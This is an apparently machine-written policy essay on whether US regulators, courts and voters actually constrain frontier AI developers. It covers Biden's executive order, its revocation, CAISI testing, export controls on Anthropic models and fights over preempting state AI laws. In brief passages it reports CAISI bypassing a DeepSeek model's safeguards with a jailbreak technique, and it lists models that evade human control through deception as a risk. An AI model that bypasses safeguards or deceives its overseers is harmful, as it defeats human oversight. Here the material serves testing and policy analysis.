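# Whether US democratic institutions actually constrain frontier AI developers

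## The claim that American developers answer to regulators, courts and voters

Most of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually called frontier developers, are American. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several US laws set the threshold for a frontier developer at training runs above 10^26 computing operations. The American developers' closest rivals are Chinese. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition between the two countries, reported estimates that put American systems at least several months ahead.

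Developers in either country may eventually build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, and a good deal of American policy debate concerns who gets there first. One argument for preferring an American winner is that American companies have to answer to somebody. In steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. American frontier developers face regulators, courts, a free press and elections.
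2. Pressure from these institutions makes the developers more careful about what they train, test, release and disclose.
3. Developers in China face less pressure of this kind.
4. Whether superintelligence turns out safe depends heavily on how careful its first builder is.
5. So it is safer if an American developer builds it first.

The conclusion is a comparison, so it fails without the third step, which is easy to leave out. That step is also less obvious than it sounds, because China has binding registration and content rules for AI. Events can test the second step most directly. Between 2023 and December 2026, American institutions had many chances to change what developers did, including through an executive order, state laws, lawsuits, federal contracts and an election.

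### Two claims that people run together

Many more people defend a similar-sounding argument for an American lead, that democracies would use powerful AI better than dictatorships would. This use claim concerns who holds the finished system and what they do with it, whereas the accountability claim concerns how developers behave while building it.

Whether an AI system can be controlled is a separate question from whether its developer's country is democratic. A careful Chinese company might build a perfectly controllable system and hand it to a government that uses it for repression. If a careless American company built a system that nobody could control, it would hardly matter that the United States holds elections.

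In *Who will control the future of AI?*, published in the Washington Post in July 2024, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman offered a choice between an AI that the US and its allies spread around the world and one that authoritarian governments use to spy on their citizens and build cyberweapons. He listed four things for the US to get right: security against theft, data centers and power plants, a commercial diplomacy that includes export controls, and new international bodies to set norms. None of these is a law that would let an American regulator stop an American model. GZERO Media, in *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, detected a general undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. Altman wrote that "democratic AI" was ahead because the political system had empowered companies, entrepreneurs and academics to build. That argument credits freedom, and it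 doesn't support the idea that oversight makes American companies safer.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the use claim at much greater length in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He warned that a dictator with superintelligence could police a population with obedient robots and never again fear a coup. His argument about safety depends on the size of the US lead over China, not on accountability. With a two-year lead, the US could delay for six months at a critical moment or move much of its computing power to safety research, but with a two-month lead it would have no margin. Aschenbrenner thought that no lab had yet shown much willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and he dismissed the labs' safety committees as "pretty meaningless".

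In *IV. The Project*, the chapter on government control, Aschenbrenner treats courts and checks and balances as restraints on the state, and gives them as his reason for wanting superintelligence under a government chain of command. He describes the private labs as startups with ordinary commercial incentives, and doubts that regulation could keep up once AI begins to speed up its own development. A reader who accepts all this should find private development in America alarming. A lead only creates an opportunity to slow down, and someone still has to make a company take it while its domestic competitors are close behind. If the accountability claim were true, regulators, courts and voters would do this.

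Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the use claim but attaches conditions to it. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines, and concluded that it matters all the more that the most powerful nations be democracies. According to The Decoder's article *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, an earlier essay of his argued that democracies should not use AI in ways that would make them resemble their autocratic adversaries.

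*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) mostly describes gaps in accountability. It argues that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either companies or governments, and that the laws Anthropic had supported until then, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures, no longer go far enough. It proposes mandatory outside testing for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and a government power to block a model that fails. These proposals suggest that Amodei does not think American developers are already sufficiently accountable. The essay also calls on governments to make other developers give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, a step Anthropic was taking voluntarily.

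Amodei comes closer to the accountability claim in two passages. One describes public worry about AI as democratic accountability working properly, although the effect Amodei has in mind is that policymakers have become more willing to act. The other, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), says that the risks depend on the people who build AI "and the societies that govern it". That makes governance important but leaves open whether American governance is any good.

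Of the developers' own statements, Anthropic's policy paper comes closest to the full claim. Anthropic argued that the political system in which the most advanced AI is created will shape the rules for developing it, and that those rules will help determine whether it is safe. Anthropic also cited evidence that American developers are more careful than Chinese ones. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, used a common technique for getting around safeguards on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American comparison models.

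That is a large difference between companies, but it would look the same if American labs were more careful because of whom they hire or what their business customers demand. Anthropic does not credit regulators or courts with it. Anthropic also warned in the paper that governments in a neck-and-neck race could become reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind, which is a problem for the accountability claim. If so, the need to beat China becomes a reason to weaken the oversight that would make an American victory safer.

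The plainest statement of the accountability claim comes from a comment on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) asked why artificial general intelligence (AGI) under the US government should be better than AGI under the Chinese Communist Party. One reply suggested that American checks and balances, including voters, the press, the judiciary and nonprofits, could improve regulation, encourage responsible decisions in a government project, or stop someone from using an early system to seize power. Even this reply is tentative, and two of the three benefits concern the state more than private companies. Another commenter, Jackson Wagner, cited China's far smaller community of people working on AI safety, a reason that has little to do with institutions.

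The accountability claim is more a background assumption than a worked-out position, at least among the prominent advocates of an American lead. It is still worth testing, because without it the case for American superintelligence has little bearing on whether that superintelligence will be built safely.

### What the critics dispute

Some critics deny that American developers are under much pressure. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described the status quo as a handful of "unencumbered" companies racing for market share and investors' money. Karpf thinks that regulation shapes what companies do, but complains that there is too little of it and that Amodei, whose company was preparing to sell shares to the public, is the wrong person to set the pace. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes the related objection that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked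 the public whether it wanted their systems. Most companies never ask the public about their products, so this can't count for much alone, but it is a fair reminder that Americans vote for officials and not on AI models.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so careful American developers would run out of time, and an agreement with China is probably necessary. If Lifland is right, even real accountability at home might not be enough to make an American win safe.

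Other critics dispute the use claim. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's case about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Forethought, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, prefers democracies to authoritarian states and would trust a coalition of democracies more than any single one, because each member would insist on checks against the others. These disputes do not settle how carefully American companies build AI.

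### Who can bind a company in the United States

Congress has the strongest tools. A statute can require tests, set fines or ban a product if both chambers pass it and the president signs it, or if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. But Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei worried that in that time AI might go from an amusing toy to something with the abilities of a country of geniuses.

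Federal agencies write and enforce detailed rules, but only with powers that Congress has given them. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft because a statute allows it to. Amodei wants the government to have a similar power over AI models, which would need a new law to last.

A president can act without Congress by issuing an executive order, which instructs federal agencies. The order rests on powers the president already has, and the next president can revoke it. An order that binds a private company generally has to rely on an existing statute, and the Defense Production Act is one candidate. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a study of what a government takeover of AI development might look like, notes that the act lets the executive branch compel companies to accept contracts that national defense requires.

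States can also pass binding laws for companies that do business within their borders. California matters most, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. But Congress can override state laws, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. This is called preemption. Congress may bar states by statute from regulating a subject, or a court may find that a state law conflicts with a federal one, and in either case the state law loses its force. An executive order alone cannot preempt state law. A president can send federal lawyers to challenge a state's AI law, but they need a legal ground that a judge will accept.

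Each state also has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, whom voters elect in most states. Attorneys general can investigate companies and sue them under state law, including older consumer protection laws that don't mention AI, so they don't need to wait for a legislature to pass new ones.

Courts act only when somebody brings a case. A judge can then award damages or order a company to change what it does. Since lawsuits can take years, a judge may also grant a preliminary injunction, which stops or requires conduct while the case continues. Journalists can expose a practice and voters can remove a governor, but neither can order a developer to change. The developer has to change only if somebody with legal authority, or with money it needs, responds.

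Much of what developers do about safety is not required by law. Many publish a safety framework, a document describing how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Where no law requires one, the framework is a voluntary public commitment, and breaking it carries no legal penalty of its own, though an attorney general might still sue on the ground that it misled customers. A binding rule is one that the developer cannot lawfully ignore and that someone independent of the developer can enforce.

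### What would count as a constraint

The accountability claim holds only if American institutions constrain developers. An institution does this when a law, order, ruling or vote, or the credible threat of one, makes a developer train, test, release or disclose differently than it otherwise would.

An institution could force a company to reveal information, punish it, or stop it. These powers are very different. For example, a duty to report an accident may help the public a great deal without helping to prevent the accident.

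It also matters whether anyone used the power. A fine that no official has ever imposed may have no effect, or it may deter companies so well that they all obey. Threats therefore count too, provided the developer had reason to believe them.

The most important question is what the developer changed. A company that pays a settlement but keeps training and releasing models as before has not been constrained in this sense. Laws that require what a company already does are harder to classify. They change nothing when they take effect, but they remove the option of quietly stopping later, which could matter when competition intensifies.

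Finally, a statute is harder to undo than a company's promise or an executive order, because repealing it takes another vote of the legislature. A company can drop a promise whenever it likes, and a new president can cancel an order with a signature.

It is hard to prove that regulators, courts or voters caused a developer to do something, because the developer may have several reasons for doing it, including its leaders' own beliefs. Anthropic, for example, made its commitment on outside evaluators unilaterally. It also helped pass disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, so its compliance with those laws is weak evidence that they forced it to do anything. A developer that had opposed the laws would be a better test.

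Companies also face pressure from the job market. Amodei described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. He said that after a few recruits had done this, the other companies almost always took an interest in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, since it implies that Anthropic's existence is good for everyone's safety, but the mechanism is plausible, and most of it would work without any regulator.

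Fear of liability is different because it is an effect of American courts, and so does support the accountability claim. It leaves little evidence, however, since a company that delays a product on its lawyers' advice seldom announces the reason, and there is no lawsuit to read afterwards. European law also makes the effect of American institutions harder to isolate. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models on the European market, wherever their makers are based, and a developer that writes safety documents to comply with the Act may well use the same documents in California. Any resulting benefit to Americans is due to European legislators.

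Companies' own explanations are weak evidence, since a developer may prefer to credit its principles for a step its lawyers demanded. A change is better evidence of outside pressure when it follows soon after a specific order or threat, disadvantages the company, and occurs at developers that had resisted it. If developers drop a practice after the rule requiring it is repealed, the rule was probably sustaining it. If they continue, something else is enough to sustain the practice now, even if the rule started it.

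## Biden's AI executive order and its revocation

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, a few months after leading developers made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Most of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), consisted of instructions to federal agencies. Neil Chilson, who criticized it before Congress in March 2024, counted 136 requirements, according to The Washington Times (2024). The duties it placed on frontier developers took up about a page, in section 4.2.

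### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards against dangerous uses.

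It is hard to know in advance whether a model will meet that description, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until Commerce chose its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

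Developers had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who held the model weights, the numbers that determine a model's outputs, and how the company guarded them against theft
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or unwanted behavior, and what the company had done in response.

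The order's testing duty was limited. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidance on red-teaming. Until NIST did so, developers had to report only the results of any tests they had run on a few dangers, including biological weapons and self-replication, so a company that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report on it. Section 4.2 also gave Commerce no power to delay a training run or block a release if the results were alarming.

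### Why a law from 1950

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so Biden turned to the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the national defense. As Lawfare explains, he based the AI reporting requirements on the act's information-gathering provisions rather than its power over defense contracts. Those provisions let the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether industry can meet defense needs.

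Commerce therefore had to present AI safety as a question of military supply. In its proposal for a permanent reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024), it noted that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI. It said the government needed to know which companies were building stronger models, whether those models were reliable enough for defense work, and whether an enemy could sabotage them. Commerce included biological weapons and self-replication in the same argument, saying that the defense industry must prepare for hostile uses of AI.

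Critics thought this stretched the act too far. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that the act was narrow in scope and that earlier presidents had used it for tangible supply and production crises. Chilson told Congress that the president had no authority to impose such obligations on private companies, and that the order would let the government watch a whole industry for risks unrelated to production. Republican senator Mike Rounds said in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) that "There's not a national emergency" on AI.

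The administration answered that it was only gathering information and did not intend to approve or reject models (Axios, 2023). This seems a fairly good defense of a one-time survey, since the act expressly allows industry studies. It is less convincing for a permanent reporting system that many supporters wanted mainly for public safety. No court appears to have ruled on the point before the order was revoked, so nobody knows whether the reporting requirement would have survived a legal challenge.

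### What Commerce collected

On January 26, 2024, two days before its deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. It later confirmed that it had collected information through the survey. The answers are confidential under the act, so outsiders cannot tell how complete or candid they were.

Companies may have had little to report. In September 2024 the Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, and that the training threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". The reports could still cover planned models, and the government was mostly asking about those.

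The proposed rule of September 11, 2024 would have made the survey a quarterly requirement. A notice due on April 15, for instance, would have listed every training run above 10^26 operations that the company planned to start by October 15. This could have given the government up to six months' warning of a frontier training run. Commerce would then have sent questions about security and test results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. Commerce estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year complying, equivalent to about two and a half full-time jobs.

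The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which proposed the rule, described the information as vital for ensuring that models meet "stringent standards for safety and reliability". The proposal set no such standards, so a developer could have complied by reporting its test results, however poor they were.

Public comments closed on October 11, 2024, and Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office just over three months later. In February 2026, FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231* still listed only the proposal. There is no public record of Commerce penalizing a company under section 4.2, or of a developer changing how it trained, tested or released a model because of that section. The only visible effect was that developers disclosed information to the government that they might otherwise have kept private.

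### Revocation and replacement

Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The U.S. Code records the revocation as item (ggg) in a long list in section 2 of another executive order. Three days later Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The new order directed presidential advisers to write an AI action plan and to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

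The administration's main reason was that regulation would slow American companies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House objected that Biden's order had foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime. That objection is about where the order might have led, and it is easier to defend than an objection to what section 4.2 required. Trump made a stronger claim in a later order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), where he credited "tremendous technological growth" partly to the removal of Biden-era constraints. It is hard to see how ending a reporting duty that would have taken 5,000 hours a year across the industry could have contributed much to that growth.

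The Action Plan kept federal testing. It instructed CAISI to collaborate with leading American developers, according to NIST's list of the center's work.

### CAISI and its testing agreements

CAISI began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It signed research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. These agreements did not end with the order because section 4.2 had not required them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the institute but changed its name and purpose in June 2025. The Commerce Department described the new center as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in the title of its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

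Testing then expanded. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said the center had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers could find out what the models could do. This testing is more intrusive than anything in section 4.2, which only called for companies' own results.

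But a developer can decline to sign. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the center's official page, describes the agreements as voluntary and mentions no power to require a test or stop a release. The page's title is the center's latest name as of November 2026, and "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The center's assigned focus is demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of human control, which Biden's order named explicitly, is not among the examples. Besides testing, the center must resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

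It is also small and unsettled. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lasted days and the next a few months, and in November 2026 the head of NIST was filling in as director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would answer to two White House advisers. Supporters think closer ties to the White House might bring more money and prominence, while critics fear it could alter or suppress awkward findings.

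In August 2026 members of Congress asked why the center had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems. NIST's list does show that the center has released assessments of Chinese models and, more recently, a guide to handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. But the center's confidential tests are of little use to Americans who want to know whether an American model is safe, because it publishes little about them.

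### The 2026 order and the Anthropic shutdown

Trump issued his own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, on June 2, 2026. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), it was a scaled-back version of a draft he had refused to sign on May 21, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Under the order, the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that these provisions do not authorize a mandatory license or approval for new models.

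The administration finished the voluntary framework on August 3. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the administration had not disclosed the document, the metrics or a start date. CBS News, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), found that the framework was still unpublished in September. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), criticized the arrangement because the same agency sets and applies the threshold, with no outside check. Nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes, even though its classified expertise may well make it the best judge of cyberattacks.

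In mid-June 2026, less than two weeks after the administration disclaimed any licensing power, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two frontier models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing security concerns. The controls barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The controls led Anthropic to disable both models. The company objected that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (Fortune, 2026), and added that no developer could yet make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass.

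The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days. Meanwhile, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers, at the government's request. A company could ordinarily refuse such a request easily, but OpenAI had just seen the government impose controls on a competitor.

This was a far stronger constraint than anything under Biden's order because it kept finished models from customers. It is unclear whether it made those models safer. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to a later Fortune report (2026). But Axios could not establish what technical or policy changes Anthropic had made, and described the result as an ad hoc regulatory environment (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Other developers learned that the government could shut them down,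 but not how to avoid it.

### How much the revocation removed

Trump arguably abolished a real constraint. Section 4.2 was legally binding, and the reports it required would have become more valuable as companies passed the 10^26 threshold. Neither CAISI's agreements nor the 2026 order requires developers to tell the federal government before starting a large training run. The 2026 framework is voluntary and focuses on cyber capabilities.

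Biden's order required little of AI developers beyond disclosure, and the Commerce Department had barely begun to collect those disclosures when the order was revoked. The order never required companies to let the government test their models, so the fact that testing continued after January 2025 is weak evidence that the order was unnecessary. A better argument is that there is no known decision about a model that section 4.2 of the order changed.

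On balance, the second reading fits what had happened by January 2025, and the first fits what might have happened afterwards. The revocation mostly took away future information. The Biden administration is partly to blame, because it took more than ten months to propose a permanent rule and then ran out of time to finalize it. The Trump administration could have repealed a final rule too, but an agency normally has to give notice and hear comments first, which takes longer than revoking an executive order.

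Short-lived rules probably also affect companies less while they are in force. A developer planning its models two years ahead had little reason to reorganize its work around a duty that might end after the next election. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, so the revocation was a case of a politician answering to voters, who can loosen the rules on developers through elections as easily as they can tighten them.

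The powers underlying the order survived its revocation, and a president could still use old statutes against a developer, as the export controls showed. The next president can likewise revoke Trump's 2026 order or close CAISI's voluntary program. The 10^26 threshold has lasted better than any other part of Biden's order because state legislators copied it into laws that no president can revoke.

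## The attempts to override state AI laws

A president cannot revoke a state law, but Congress can override one. In 2025 Republicans in Washington tried to override state AI laws, first through a budget bill and then through a defense bill. When both efforts failed, Trump sought a similar result by executive order.

### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill, which Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. It would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted generally applicable laws and, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, laws that facilitated AI. The bill contained no federal safety rules for developers to replace the state ones.

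The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, 2025. The vote is poor evidence of support for the moratorium, since members were also voting on taxes, Medicaid and much else. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican whose opposition would have been enough to defeat the bill, said later that she had not known about the AI clause and would have voted no because of it.

Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions unrelated to federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, therefore made it a funding condition. States would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to get a share of $500 million in new federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Opponents feared that the wording also endangered money from the existing $42 billion broadband program.

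*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Cruz argued state regulation would impede the market. State attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected, but it was Marsha Blackburn who sank the moratorium. She is a Republican senator from Tennessee, which had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to cut the pause to five years and to exempt some laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. The exemptions applied only to laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so few laws might have qualified. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, saying it would let technology companies continue to exploit children, creators and conservatives.

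On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment removing the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz joined the majority once he lacked the votes to win. The vote left states free to act but required nothing of developers. That September, California passed a frontier safety law that it could not have enforced under the House text.

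Republican leaders tried again in November. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they wanted to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump backed the idea a day later, warning that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race." Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called the proposal a poison pill. Jonathan Walter, an adviser at a civil rights coalition, told Quinlan that the proposal had nothing to do with defense, and observed that few prominent Republicans had publicly supported it. Negotiators left the ban out of the bill in early December.

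### The December 2025 executive order

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In it, he complained that 50 sets of state rules burden companies, especially startups. He also said that some states force "ideological bias" into models and that some regulate business outside their borders. He singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, saying it might force AI models to produce false results.

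Since an executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, Trump told agencies to use the powers they already had:

- Section 3: the Attorney General must create an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with federal regulations or is unlawful for some other reason.
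- Section 4: within 90 days, the Secretary of Commerce must publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list must include laws that make models alter truthful outputs, and laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- Section 5: Commerce must deny listed states the money left over from the broadband program once networks are paid for, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies must consider limiting grants to states that have no conflicting AI law or that promise not to enforce it while they receive the money.
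- Section 6: after Commerce publishes its list, the head of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has 90 days to start considering a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- Section 7: within 90 days, the head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.
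- Section 8: two White House advisers must draft a preemption bill for Congress. It must leave alone state laws on child safety, most rules on data centers, and states' own purchases and use of AI.

The parts about disclosure matter most to frontier developers because the state frontier laws mostly require disclosure. If a court agreed that forcing a company to describe its safety procedures violates its freedom of speech, those laws would lose much of their content.

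A year later the order had produced little that binds anyone. The White House published its legislative recommendations on March 20, 2026, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1, almost four months after its deadline, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The commission suggested in the statement that federal law implicitly preempts laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, and a policy statement would not bind a court.

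The task force's work had not led to a court ruling by late November 2026, judging from Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That article goes through the year's federal actions one by one and mentions no published Commerce list, no state that lost broadband money and no FCC standard. If the list is still unpublished, the order's broadband penalty and FCC deadline would be delayed too, since both depend on it.

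Colorado is the one state that clearly retreated. Its 2024 law required developers and users of AI systems to guard against discrimination when those systems help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mostly requires companies to give notice. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

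The lawsuits probably helped cause this, but Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original law in 2024, and the legislature had already postponed it once. The Colorado law also didn't cover the dangers that the frontier laws address, such as AI-assisted biological weapons or loss of control. The retreat is better evidence that federal pressure can weaken a state law than that this pressure changed how anyone builds frontier models.

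The order did not stop other states from legislating. Illinois enacted a frontier safety law in 2026, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked him to veto it.

### State laws in exchange for federal audits

Congress would be more likely to preempt state laws if it offered something in return. Blackburn, who had killed the moratorium, released a draft bill in 2026 whose full title included the goal of eliminating "regulatory interstate chaos". Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* describes it as a sweeping bill that would also repeal Section 230, which protects internet companies from most liability for what their users post. In 2025 she seems to have objected less to national rules than to losing state protections without getting federal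 ones.

The more important attempt came on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the moratorium. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), he spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities.

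Under the draft, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. In return, the federal government would take on these powers over the largest developers:

- They would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
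- Within a year of enactment, each would have to retain an independent auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditor would see unredacted records and judge whether the company's precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate.
- The federal Attorney General and state attorneys general could seek court orders and fines of up to $1 million a day.

The draft would also have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, as Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). This would have been a large change for a body that relied on voluntary agreements. But Bullock found that although CAISI could punish a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, a developer that complied with both requirements might not have to act on the auditor's findings.

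*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, says the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and preempt a California law requiring developers of any size to summarize their training data. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill itself did not distinguish between federalizing and preempting a law. Either way, the states would have lost their own rules, though their attorneys general could have enforced the federal ones.

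It is harder to determine how many other laws would have been overridden. The draft preserved state rules about the use or deployment of AI, but a rule about deployment can force a company to change how it trains a model. For example, a state might require that chatbots sold there never describe sexual conduct while posing as a child. If the only practical way to comply is to train the model differently, a court could decide that the rule regulates development.

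Bullock expects courts to judge such laws by their effect rather than their wording, and cites the Supreme Court's decision in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs, while a federal law barred states from adding to its rules for slaughterhouses. The Court struck down the sales ban because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses. On this reading, the AI draft would also have overridden parts of a Texas law, Colorado's new law and perhaps many state laws on children's chatbots.

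Many groups objected. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control, but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states. A House Democratic commission on AI said the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also found opposition among industry and labor groups.

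Bullock judged that the draft had the best federal framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good as written, because its preemption was too broad. He would have accepted a bill that displaced only state laws on frontier AI.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues came close to that on July 23, 2026, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning independent audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. Laws protecting children and rules for companies that deploy AI would remain in force.

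The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) also describes a power, absent from the state frontier laws, for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Auditors of the largest developers would have to report any imminent catastrophic risk they found to the Secretary within 72 hours.

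The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department had no such procedure in June 2026, when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 model. The Act would therefore both strengthen and limit federal power, and it is the only one of these proposals that would let an official stop a dangerous training run.

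The House referred the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's record showed no further action by September 2026. That month, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

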